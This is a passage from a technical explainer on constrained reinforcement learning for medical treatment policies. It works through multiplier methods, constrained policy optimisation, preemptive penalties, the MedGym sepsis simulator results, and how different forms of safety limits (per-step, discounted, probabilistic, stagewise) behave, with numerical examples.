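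The right weight also depends on the data and the limit. If better records show that A causes adverse events in 6 per cent of patients rather than 10, the weight at which the program changes its choice rises from 0.75 to 1.5. At a weight of 1, the program then switches from giving everyone B to giving everyone A, which breaks the limit even though A is safer than first estimated. Under the original estimate, if the limit were 10 per cent, A for everyone would be best, and the program would choose it at any weight below 0.75. If the limit were 1 per cent, neither treatment would be acceptable.

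Whoever sets the limit would probably still find the figure of 0.75 useful, because it is the number of percentage points by which recovery rises for each extra percentage point of adverse events that the hospital tolerates. Moving the limit from 5 to 6 per cent, for example, would raise recovery from 76.25 to 77 per cent.

For a course of treatment with a finite number of states and known probabilities, the same calculation becomes a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Kushwaha and colleagues use one unknown, $x(s,a)$, for each pair of state and treatment, which is the discounted share of time that patients spend in state $s$ and receive treatment $a$. Total reward and total cost are both sums of these shares, each multiplied by a fixed number. Further equations ensure that patients enter each state as often as the treatments chosen earlier would send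 them there.

### Is a coin toss acceptable in medicine?

The optimum in the example assigns treatment at random, so two identical patients could receive different treatments. Clinical trials also randomize, but they do so because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Here the hospital already knows the risks and benefits of both.

Comparing the limit to a scarce resource gives only a weak defence of the lottery. The hospital can accept only a certain number of adverse events, and the lottery gives every patient the same chance of the more effective treatment. But patients who need the last ventilator compete for it, while one patient's risk of an adverse event takes nothing from the next patient. Here, patients compete only because the hospital chose to limit the average risk. After the draw, patients on A face a 10 per cent risk, so the mixture would fail a limit of 5 per cent for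 each patient. Under such a limit everyone would receive B, unless the hospital changed the limit for patients who, knowing the figures, prefer A.

Many learning methods produce a probability for each treatment, and removing the randomness afterwards by always giving the most likely treatment can break the safety limit. In the example, this is safe only because B is more likely. If the limit were 7 per cent, the optimum would give A to 62.5 per cent of patients. Always choosing the more likely treatment would then give A to everyone and cause adverse events in 10 per cent.

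McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, looks from the start for deterministic policies, which involve no randomness, on the grounds that they are predictable and easier to trust. The linear programme gives the best randomised policy, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable as the problem grows. McMahan's algorithm instead finds a deterministic policy as close to the best as the user asks, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the precision required.

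The algorithm reverses the problem by finding the lowest cost that achieves a required total reward. It tracks the reward still required alongside the patient's state. For each treatment, it sets how much reward must come from each possible next state, and it rounds these amounts to keep their number manageable. The method needs a finite number of states, like the 750 patient groups of the AI Clinician, with known probabilities of moving between them. It can keep either the expected total cost or every actual total cost within one limit. It cannot handle a chance constraint or several limits at once, such as the Association's three glucose ceilings. McMahan notes that in either case no efficient algorithm can come close to the best deterministic policy.

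A simpler solution is to use the differences between patients. Suppose half the patients are frail and half are robust. Treatment A causes adverse events in 15 per cent of the frail and 5 per cent of the robust, so the average is still 10 per cent, and everything else stays as before. If the hospital gives A to every robust patient and B to every frail one, 77 per cent recover and 3.5 per cent have an adverse event. Both figures are better than with the coin toss, and no patient faces a risk above 5 per cent. The constrained optimum under a limit on the average would also give A to about 23 per cent of the frail, chosen at random, to gain another 0.7 points of recovery, which a doctor would probably find hard to defend.

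As the policy distinguishes more kinds of patient, it needs almost no randomness. The linear programme has an optimum that randomises in at most as many states as there are safety limits, so with one limit and 750 patient groups, at most one group needs a random choice. If the measure of frailty is continuous, the optimum is a cut-off on that measure.

### Finding the weight automatically

Most learning programs cannot solve a linear programme, because they don't know the probabilities and have far too many states. The usual alternative keeps the penalty but lets the program adjust its weight. The starting point is the Lagrangian, which combines the reward with the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit:

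$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]+\lambda d$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is zero or more. For a fixed $\lambda$, the second form is an ordinary penalised reward with weight $\lambda$, plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. Any standard learning method can therefore find the best policy for that $\lambda$.

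To find the right $\lambda$, take the value of that best policy and choose the $\lambda$ that makes it as small as possible. In the two-treatment example the value is

$$\max\,(0.80-0.05\lambda,\;\; 0.74+0.03\lambda)$$

where the first term is for A and the second for B. One falls as $\lambda$ rises and the other grows, so the maximum is smallest where they meet, at $\lambda=0.75$. The value there is 0.7625, exactly the recovery rate of the constrained optimum.

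A program finds this point by small corrections. The slope of the value with respect to $\lambda$ is $d-J_C$, so moving downhill means

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the cost is above its limit the multiplier rises, and if it is below the multiplier falls.

With $\alpha=2$ and a multiplier of 0, the program first chooses A. The cost exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the multiplier rises by 0.10. The same happens in each of the next six rounds, until the multiplier reaches 0.70. It then continues as follows.

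| Multiplier | Treatment chosen | Cost minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A | +0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | B | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| 0.74 | A | +0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | B | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.78 | B | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.72 | A | +0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.82 | B | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| 0.76 | B | −0.03 | 0.70 |

After eight rounds the multiplier is back at 0.70 and the cycle repeats. The program chose A in three of the eight rounds, or 37.5 per cent, so its average over the cycle matches the constrained optimum. But each round's policy gives either A to everyone or B to everyone, so the latest version is never the constrained optimum, whenever training stops.

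### Why the multiplier reacts late

A real program changes its policy gradually instead of jumping from A to B, but it swings for a related reason. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, when no more pressure is needed. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit. While the cost stays there, the multiplier shrinks until the policy becomes dangerous again. In one of their simulated robot tasks, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training.

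Making the multiplier faster is not an easy cure, since the proofs that the method eventually reaches a safe policy assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues borrow a remedy from engineering, where thermostats and autopilots face the same problem. They add two terms to the running total:

$$\lambda=\Big(K_I\sum_{j\le k} e_j+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})^+\Big)^+$$

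Here $e_k$ is the present violation, $J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1}$ is the latest change in cost, and the three $K$s are fixed strengths. As before, $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative values into zero. The middle term becomes zero as soon as the violation ends, and the last term acts while the cost is still rising towards the limit. On the robot tasks, this damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations, but it required choosing three strengths instead of one.

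Feng (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, traces many violations to programs that maximise reward at every update. This takes them to the edge of the limit, where a small error in the estimated cost is enough to put them over it. If a program estimates the rate of adverse events from 100 simulated patients, a policy with a true rate of 7 per cent has a 29 per cent chance of producing five events or fewer and appearing to meet a limit of 5 per cent. A program that compares many policies and keeps the best of those that appear safe will tend to pick ones whose danger it has underestimated. Feng's method becomes more cautious when a violation is likely, and it cut violations by up to 99 per cent compared with earlier methods.

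The swings matter even when a medical program is trained in a simulator, because the final policy may come from a dangerous part of the cycle. Testing that policy's cost on simulated patients that weren't used to choose it would reveal this.

### Taking small steps inside the limit

Achiam and colleagues build the limit into every update. Their method, constrained policy optimisation, considers only policies close to the present one, $\pi_k$, and picks the best of those that it expects to meet the limit:

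$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected extra total reward from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and then returning to the present policy. $A_C$ is the same quantity for the cost. Both averages run over the states the present policy visits, so the program can estimate them from trajectories it already has. The last condition keeps the new treatment probabilities within a distance $\delta$ of the present ones, an area called the trust region.

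This is still too hard to solve for a large neural network, so the method replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations. Written for a change $\Delta$ in the network's parameters, much as *CSPO* (2026) sets it out, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+b^{\top}\Delta\le d,\qquad \Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of the reward and the cost, and $H$ converts a change in parameters into a distance between policies.

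In the two-treatment example, the only parameter is the share of patients who receive A. Suppose this share starts at 20 per cent, where the rate of adverse events is 3.6 per cent, and can move by at most 10 points per update. The first update raises the share to 30 per cent and the rate to 4.4 per cent. A second full step would raise the rate to 5.2 per cent, which is over the limit, so the program raises the share by only 7.5 points, to 37.5 per cent. This is the constrained optimum, so later updates leave the share unchanged. The rate stays within the limit throughout.

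The example is kind to the method because its cost really is a straight line. Over a course of treatment, changing an early dose changes which states the patient reaches later, and the approximation misses part of the effect. Achiam and colleagues prove how bad the error can be if the program solves the first of the two problems exactly:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

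where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\delta=0.01$ and a small $\epsilon_C$ of 0.01, the second term is 14. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible total is 100, so a policy with a limit of 5 could reach 19 without contradicting the theorem. Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that would never break the limit in theory, but its steps are too small to be practical. The method's safety therefore rests on how well it does in experiments. On that score, Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on simulated robots in which plain multiplier methods did as well or better.

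Starting training from a dangerous policy creates another difficulty. If 90 per cent of patients receive A, the rate of adverse events is 9.2 per cent, and no move of 10 points brings it down to 5 per cent. To solve this, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, again use a penalty, but apply it to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Every policy then has a score, and the program can improve from any starting point. They prove that a fixed penalty weight gives the same optimum as the constraint if it is at least as large as the right multiplier.

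That seems to contradict the earlier finding that no fixed weight works, but the penalty is different. In the example, with a weight of 1, the score is

$$0.74+0.06p-\max(0,\;0.08p-0.03)$$

It rises until $p=0.375$ and falls afterwards, so the program stops at the optimum. With a weight of 0.5 it would keep rising and everyone would receive A. The penalties on individual events in the last section could not do this, because a single adverse event doesn't show whether the average is above 5 per cent. The program has to estimate the average over many patients and penalise the excess.

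Projection methods update the policy in two steps. The first step improves the reward as much as possible, ignoring the limit, and the second moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit. The first step would take a share of 30 per cent to 40, and the second would bring it back to 37.5. The second step relies on the same approximate cost, so it can land on either side of the limit, which could explain why reports disagree on how these methods fail. Sun and colleagues find that the resulting policies are often too cautious to be useful. In the robot experiments in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025), a projection method earned high rewards on two tasks but had difficulty getting its cost under the limit.

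### Penalties that begin before the limit

A plain multiplier grows only after a violation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, start to penalise the policy as it approaches the limit. Let $x$ be the predicted cost minus the limit, so that $x$ is negative while the policy is safe. Their penalty is

$$\varphi_\tau(x)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\ln(-x) & x\le -\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\\[2mm] \tau x-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\ln\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}+\dfrac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

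The logarithm rises more steeply as $x$ approaches zero. Just before the limit, a straight line replaces it, which keeps the penalty finite if the policy crosses the limit. The slope of the curve acts as a multiplier, so the program doesn't have to learn one. With $\tau=100$, the slope is 0.33 when the cost is 3 percentage points below the limit and 10 when it is 0.1 points below.

In the two-treatment example, the program stops where this slope equals 0.75. At that point, 21 per cent of patients receive A, 75.25 per cent of patients recover, and the rate of adverse events is 3.7 per cent, which is 1.33 percentage points below the limit. The policy settles on a mixture and does not cycle, but it loses one percentage point of recovery. Yang and colleagues prove that, without a further term that they add, the loss is at most the number of constraints divided by $\tau$, which here is exactly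 one point. Raising $\tau$ to 1,000 cuts the loss to a tenth of a point but makes the penalty rise much more abruptly.

The additional term is a bonus for exploring near the limit, and it is larger for actions that strongly affect the cost. Yang and colleagues intend it to encourage safe behaviour, but the formula as written uses only the size of the effect, so an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The penalty should outweigh the bonus for dangerous actions, but this would need checking in a medical program.

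The method was tested on four simulated robots that earn rewards for walking or running and incur costs for moving too fast. The table gives the average cost over six training runs and the half-width of its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Robot | Limit | Multiplier method | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 449 ± 8 |
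| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 |

The preemptive penalty kept the average cost under the limit every time and earned more reward than the multiplier method on all four robots. The much narrower intervals matter more for medicine, because they mean a single training run is likely to give an acceptable policy. Starting the penalty early cannot be the whole explanation, because an older method that also uses a logarithmic barrier exceeded the limit on three of the four robots.

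Hazra and colleagues also act before the limit is reached, by adding a small incentive for lower costs that levels off once the policy is well inside the safe region. Without the levelling off, a program could get more reward by being extremely cautious than by doing its task. With a patient, such caution might mean withholding treatment. Neither group tested its method on real or simulated patients.

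### A comparison on simulated sepsis patients

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) compare medical programs with and without a constraint in *MedGym*. They built 770 simulators, each from the MIMIC-III record of one patient with sepsis, by combining simple equations for the body with a neural network that corrects them. A program makes 20 decisions over 96 hours to control oxygen, vasopressors and fluids. It receives a higher reward for keeping a smoothed version of the SOFA score low and for using less vasopressor.

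The cost at each decision is the number of criteria, from 0 to 3, that the patient or the treatment violates:

- the vasopressor dose is at or above a set ceiling
- lactate is at least 4.0 mmol/L
- blood oxygen saturation is 88 per cent or lower

The average cost over the 20 decisions must be at most 0.1, which allows two violations in four days. Two decisions with slightly raised lactate count the same as two with dangerously low oxygen. The constrained programs use a multiplier, updated as described above.

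Wang and colleagues trained policies for individual patients, for groups of patients whose simulators behave alike, and for the whole population. They tested all of them on the simulators of the same 70 patients, and left those patients out when training the group and population policies. They ran two standard learning methods, PPO and TRPO, with and without the constraint. Both methods limit how far the policy moves in one update. The table shows averages for decisions at fixed intervals of 4.8 hours.

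| Policy trained for | Method | Hours of high lactate, no constraint | Hours of high lactate, with constraint | Final SOFA, no constraint | Final SOFA, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | PPO | 8.6 | 2.2 | 5.32 | 5.35 |
| One patient | TRPO | 6.5 | 2.4 | 5.55 | 5.63 |
| Similar patients | PPO | 10.5 | 10.2 | 6.97 | 6.84 |
| Similar patients | TRPO | 7.5 | 8.2 | 6.68 | 6.61 |
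| Whole population | PPO | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.05 | 7.65 |
| Whole population | TRPO | 8.5 | 10.4 | 7.48 | 7.34 |

For policies trained on one patient, the constraint cut the time with high lactate by about three-quarters under PPO and almost two-thirds under TRPO, with hardly any change in SOFA. A constraint should have this effect because many treatment plans have nearly the same reward, and the constraint favours the safer ones. The pattern held in a second experiment with 15 test patients, where the share of time with acceptable lactate rose from 79 to 93 per cent under PPO and from 74 to 92 per cent under TRPO.

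The benefit disappeared for the other policies. In the eight comparisons at the group and population levels, including runs in which the program also chose when to make its next decision, the constrained version led to less time with high lactate in three and more in five. The most likely reason for the lost benefit is that the multiplier responds to costs in the training simulator, and these policies were tested on a different one. A policy for one patient is trained and tested on the same simulator. That simulator is built from the patient's entire stay, so no doctor could have the policy at the start of treatment. Wang and colleagues therefore describe this policy as an upper bound on what personalisation could achieve.

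A small number of patients who began with high lactate also account for most of the hours in these averages, while most patients never had high lactate in the simulations. The constrained PPO policies trained on one patient average 2.2 hours, with a standard deviation of 11.6. Each policy comes from a single training run, which is a weakness because multiplier methods vary so much between runs.

Wang and colleagues report lactate in detail but not the total cost, so their results do not show directly whether the policies stayed within the cost limit. The lactate figures allow a rough check. Under the constrained TRPO policy for the whole population, lactate was high for 10.4 of 96 hours, or 11 per cent of the time. If it was high equally often at the moments of decision, lactate alone contributes about 0.11 to the average cost, more than the 0.1 allowed for all three criteria together.

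The multiplier may also have risen too slowly. Its update rate is 0.05 and training allows about 98 updates, so an average cost stuck at 0.3 would raise it by only about 1. A one-point drop in SOFA over a single 4.8-hour interval is worth 4.8 in reward. Unless the software rescales the reward and cost before combining them, the program could increase its total reward by violating a criterion to lower SOFA by one point.

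The choice of what to include in the cost matters as much as the limit. Wang and colleagues also built simulators for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using artificial records modelled on MIMIC-III. Their cost counts high blood pressure, high lactate, low urine output and low oxygen, while low blood pressure affects only the reward. With fixed intervals, constrained TRPO policies trained on the test patients' own simulators kept mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above only 78 per cent of the time.

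The sepsis cost has a similar gap because none of its three criteria measures the fluid that has built up in the body. In the simulators' basic equations, more fluid lowers lactate, raises urine output and improves oxygen levels. The neural network can correct the equations where a patient's record contradicts them, but the record contains only the doses that patient received. A program could therefore meet all three criteria by giving more fluid than a real patient's lungs could tolerate.

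## Why can a limit that holds today be broken later?

A patient with diabetes has a glucose reading of 130 mg/dL, well inside the target range of 70 to 180. Two units of insulin from earlier injections are still active, and each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. Unless the patient eats, glucose will fall toward 130 − 80 = 50 mg/dL. A limit on the current reading can't prevent this, because the policy meets the limit now and breaks it only when it is too late to take the insulin back.

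The remedy is to put the limit on the level that glucose is heading for. If $G$ is the reading, $I$ the active insulin and $S$ the fall in glucose per unit, the requirement is

$$G-S\,I\ge 70,\qquad\text{or}\qquad I\le\frac{G-70}{S}$$

At 130, the limit is 1.5 active units, so the patient is half a unit over. If another patient with the same sensitivity starts the evening at 210 with no active insulin, the limit is 3.5 units. After that patient injects two units, the projected level is 130. An hour later, half a unit has acted, glucose has fallen to 190 and 1.5 units are still active, so the projected level is still 130. That projection changes only when the patient injects, eats or does something else that affects glucose. A dose that passes this test when injected should therefore not cause a low hours later.

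The limit can fail if the estimate of $S$, the drop in glucose per unit of insulin, is wrong. The full 3.5 units take this patient to 70 if each unit lowers glucose by 40, but to 35 if each lowers it by 50. Exercise, illness and the time of day all change a person's sensitivity to insulin, so the limit needs a margin for error or has to cap the probability that glucose falls below 70.

### Harm that adds up over months

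Some chemotherapy drugs weaken the heart a little with each dose, and the damage accumulates over the patient's life. Suppose a patient can tolerate ten doses of such a drug and receives one in each treatment cycle. A limit of one dose per cycle would still allow an eleventh dose. As with active insulin, the state has to account for earlier treatment, here by including the number of doses already given.

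Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how such a count turns a limit on a total into a limit at each step. The remaining allowance $\eta$ starts at the limit $d$. After a step with cost $c_h$ it becomes

$$\eta_{h+1}=\frac{\eta_h-c_h}{\gamma}$$

The total stays within $d$ exactly when no step uses more than the remaining allowance. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), an allowance of ten doses falls by one with each dose until none remain. With a discount factor of 0.9 per cycle, the allowance after each dose is (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10, so the patient can receive the drug indefinitely. The discounted total, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, never exceeds ten. Heart damage does not fade this way, so a lifetime limit must count every dose in full.

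The allowance works for a limit on each patient's own total. If the limit is on the average over patients, the remaining allowance depends on how the policy treats everyone else, so one patient's history isn't enough to calculate it.

### What each form of limit permits

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the patient is unsafe in hour $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be the patient's total number of unsafe hours up to the horizon $H$. For longer treatments, let $R_k$ be the harm in stage $k$, where a stage might be six months on one drug.

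| Limit | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | $P(c_t=1)\le\delta$ for every $t$ | Harm to different patients in different hours, until most have had some |
| Per treatment stage | $\mathbb{E}[R_k]\le\tau_k$ for every $k$ | A stage's harm falling on a few patients or a few days |
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big]\le d$ | Very long unsafe periods for a few patients |
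| Discounted total | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]\le d$ | Far more harm late in treatment than early |
| Any violation | $P(c_t=1\text{ for some }t\le H)\le\delta$ | Unlimited further harm to a patient who has been unsafe once |
| Tail risk | $\min_z\big\{z+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-z)^+]\big\}\le d$ | A brief unsafe period for everyone |

The tail-risk formula gives the average total among the worst-off share $\alpha$ of patients, for example the worst-off 5 per cent when $\alpha=0.05$.

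A limit of 1 per cent on the risk in each hour can allow a much higher risk over several days. If the hourly risks are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe hour in 72 is $1-0.99^{72}$, or 52 per cent. That chance is only 1 per cent if the same 1 per cent of patients are unsafe in every hour, but rises to 72 per cent if a different 1 per cent are unsafe each time. To keep it to at most 5 per cent however the risks are related, the hourly limit would have to be about 0.07 per cent.

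Averages hide the opposite problem. Both of the following policies meet a limit of one unsafe hour per patient.

| Who is unsafe | Average unsafe hours | Patients with any unsafe hour | Average in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 patients in 100, for 50 hours each | 1 | 2% | 20 hours |
| Every patient, for 1 hour | 1 | 100% | 1 hour |

A hospital that limits the chance of any unsafe hour to 5 per cent would accept the policy in the top row and reject the other. A hospital that limits the average unsafe time in the worst 5 per cent of cases to ten hours would do the reverse. Which limit is appropriate depends on the harm. For a reading just below 70, the length of the episode probably matters most, but even one cardiac arrest is unacceptable.

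A count of unsafe hours stops when the patient dies, as running penalties do, so death needs its own limit or must add at least as many unsafe hours to the count as it prevents.

Wachi and colleagues include limits that must hold with probability 1, either at each step or for the total. They expect these to be safer than limits on averages, but to reduce reward. In medicine, often no policy can meet such a limit, because a few patients on insulin will drop below 70 whatever the policy does. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a looser version, in which the total must stay within its limit with a stated probability. For example, 95 per cent of patients might have to spend less than an hour a day below 70.

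Gu and colleagues also list limits on an average per step, which is the natural form for the American Diabetes Association's ceiling of 4 per cent of time below 70. Most programs nevertheless limit an expected total, usually discounted, mainly for convenience. This total has the same structure as the total reward, so a program can learn it with the same methods. Wachi and colleagues also note that the widely used software packages mostly implement limits on totals.

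### What discounting does to late harm

With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, an unsafe hour 72 hours from now has 0.485 times the weight of an unsafe hour now. One that is 30 days away has only 0.0007 times the weight. A kidney injury that takes a month to appear therefore has almost no weight in the constraint, even if the limit is very low.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, point out that discounting is equivalent to adding up undiscounted rewards until a random stopping time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the counting has a 1 per cent chance of stopping each hour and lasts 100 hours on average. This might be a fair model of a patient who could leave intensive care at any time, but it would leave out injuries from treatment that come to light after discharge, as they often do.

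Wachi and colleagues define separate discount factors for reward and cost, so a program could give more weight to early recovery and still count late harm in full. However, the usual multiplier method adds the weighted cost to the reward and learns one total, which works only if both have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, the program has to learn the two totals separately.

### From a discounted cost to the whole course

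A discounted cost can still guarantee something about the whole course of treatment if its limit is low enough. Let $J_C$ be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. The chance that a patient is unsafe at any step up to $H$ cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{any violation by }H)\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H}P(c_t=1)$$

For every step up to $H$, the weight $\gamma^t$ is at least $\gamma^H$, so $\gamma^t/\gamma^H$ is at least 1. Multiplying each term by this ratio can only make the sum larger. Adding the steps after $H$ cannot make it smaller either, which gives

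$$P(\text{any violation by }H)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\gamma^{H}}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}P(c_t=1)\;\le\;\frac{J_C}{\gamma^{H}}$$

Requiring $J_C\le\delta\gamma^H$ is therefore enough to keep the probability at or below $\delta$. Paternain and colleagues prove a theorem that amounts to the same limit. For example, 72 hours of sepsis treatment in four-hour steps involves 18 decisions, numbered 0 to 17, so $H=17$. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a target of 5 per cent, the limit is $0.05\times0.99^{17}$, or about 0.042.

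This limit is conservative for three reasons. It counts a patient once for every unsafe step, although one unsafe step is enough to make the course unsafe. It treats every violation as if it came at step 17, where the discount is largest, and so overstates early ones by up to 19 per cent. It also includes violations after the horizon. The repeated counting has the largest effect. If 2 per cent of patients are unsafe at all 18 steps and the rest are never unsafe, the true probability of a violation is 2 per cent. The discounted count is 0.33, almost eight times the limit, and the formula guarantees only that the probability is below about 39 per cent. A program would therefore reject this policy even though it meets the 5 per cent target. Rejecting it may still be better for the 2 per cent, who are unsafe for three days.

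The limit can also be too strict for any policy to meet. Paternain and colleagues prove that a solution exists if some policy keeps the chance of ever being unsafe over unlimited time below $\delta\gamma^H(1-\gamma)$. In the sepsis example this is 0.04 per cent, more than a hundred times stricter than the target. A solution may exist without such a policy, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

For treatment with no fixed end, *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between the level of safety and how long it lasts. A limit of 0.042 guarantees a risk of at most 5 per cent up to step 17, but only 10 per cent up to step 86, about two weeks into treatment. Guaranteeing 5 per cent over 30 days would require a limit of 0.008. When the length of treatment is known, it is simpler not to discount the cost. The limit is then 0.05, which is conservative only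 because of the repeated counting.

In their sepsis work, Yan and colleagues use a discounted cost that counts the steps at which the patient's state and treatment are unlike those in the records. They argue that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, a discounted limit of 5 per cent keeps the probability of a violation over the whole course within 5 per cent, with no need to multiply the limit by $\gamma^H$. The proof works only if violations after step $H$ make up for the discount on earlier ones. Suppose that 5.9 per cent of patients have one violation each, all at step 17. The discounted count is $0.059\times0.843$, or just under 0.05, so the policy meets the discounted limit even though more than 5 per cent of patients have a violation. The error is small here, but it grows with the horizon, and the lower limit of 0.042 would have prevented it. The calculation also applies only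 to patients who behave like the learned model, and Yan and colleagues describe their argument for real patients as heuristic.

Counting only a patient's first unsafe step avoids the repeated counting. Without discounting, the expected count then equals the probability of any violation. The program has to record whether the patient has already been unsafe, and after that first unsafe step, the constraint no longer protects the patient. A second limit, on the total time in danger, can provide protection from then on.

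*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead works with the probability directly. It simulates a trajectory, updates the policy and then adjusts a multiplier on the probability constraint. This avoids the loose approximation but gives the program less to learn from, because each trajectory shows only whether a violation occurred. At a target of 5 per cent, about five of every 100 simulated trajectories contain a violation.

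### A separate limit for each stage of treatment

In chronic disease, doctors may change treatment every few months instead of every few hours. Statisticians call a rule for these changes a *dynamic treatment regimen*, which is a policy with a small number of stages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, give each stage its own limit. With $Y_k$ for the benefit in stage $k$, $R_k$ for the harm and $K$ stages in all, their problem is

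$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}Y_k\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[R_1]\le\tau_1,\;\dots,\;\mathbb{E}[R_K]\le\tau_K$$

The method learns from trials that randomise patients again at each stage, usually between two treatments. To estimate the harm a rule would cause in stage $k$, it uses the patients whose randomised treatment happened to match the rule, and gives each a weight of one over the probability of that treatment:

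$$\mathbb{E}[R_k\text{ under the rule}]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R_k\,\mathbb{1}\{A_k=D_k(H_k)\}}{p(A_k\mid H_k)}\right]$$

Here $H_k$ is the patient's history, $D_k(H_k)$ is the treatment the rule recommends and $A_k is the treatment the patient received. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two treatments match and 0 if they don't. If a coin toss decided the treatment, about half the patients received the recommended one, and each of them counts twice.

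The program starts with the last stage and finds the rule with the greatest benefit that keeps that stage's harm within its limit. It then moves back one stage, where each treatment's value is its immediate benefit plus the benefit the patient can expect later under the rule already found. The program again picks the best rule within that stage's limit, and continues until it reaches the start of treatment. This turns one large problem into several small ones, each with a single constraint.

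In each small problem, the best rule compares extra benefit with extra harm. Let $\Delta_Q$ be how much more benefit one treatment brings a particular patient, now and later, and $\Delta_R$ how much more harm it causes in this stage. The patient should receive it if

$$\Delta_Q-\lambda_k\,\Delta_R>0$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier for that stage. With a multiplier of 0.5, a treatment that adds 0.4 points of benefit and 0.6 of harm is worth giving, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. One that adds only 0.2 points of benefit for the same harm is not. Liu and colleagues assume that the ratio of extra benefit to extra harm varies continuously from patient to patient. The limit then becomes a cut-off on that ratio, and the rule never has to toss a coin between treatments.

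Finding the exact cut-off from data takes too much computation, because a tiny change in the rule can switch a patient from one treatment to the other. Liu and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with sloping functions, which lets them use a support vector machine, a standard method for dividing cases into two groups. The slope makes the harm limit stricter, because a patient near the boundary also adds part of the harm of the treatment on the other side.

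In a simulated two-stage trial of 400 patients, with harm limited to 1.4 in each stage, the method produced median harm of 1.40 in the first stage and 1.41 in the second. A method that ignored harm produced 2.7 and 2.1, but its total benefit was 3.3, compared with 2.3 under the limits.

### When the harm comes a stage late

The method assumes that the harm in a stage depends on the treatment in that stage, and possibly on other features of the patient, but not on earlier treatments. Liu and colleagues call this the acute risk assumption. The method needs this assumption because it works backwards from the last stage. When that stage is checked against its limit, the earlier treatments have not yet been chosen, so the check cannot account for any harm they will cause there.

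Suppose a strong drug given in stage 1 damages the kidneys, but the damage appears only in stage 2. Whatever treatment patients receive in stage 2, 8 per cent of those who had the strong drug are harmed in that stage, compared with 2 per cent of those who had a mild one. The trial gave each drug to half the patients, so the average harm in stage 2 was 5 per cent. The program checks stage 2 first, and this average just meets the limit of 5 per cent. It then checks stage 1, where the strong drug works better and seems harmless, and recommends it for everyone. Harm in stage 2 then rises to 8 per cent, which breaks the limit even though the policy passed both checks.

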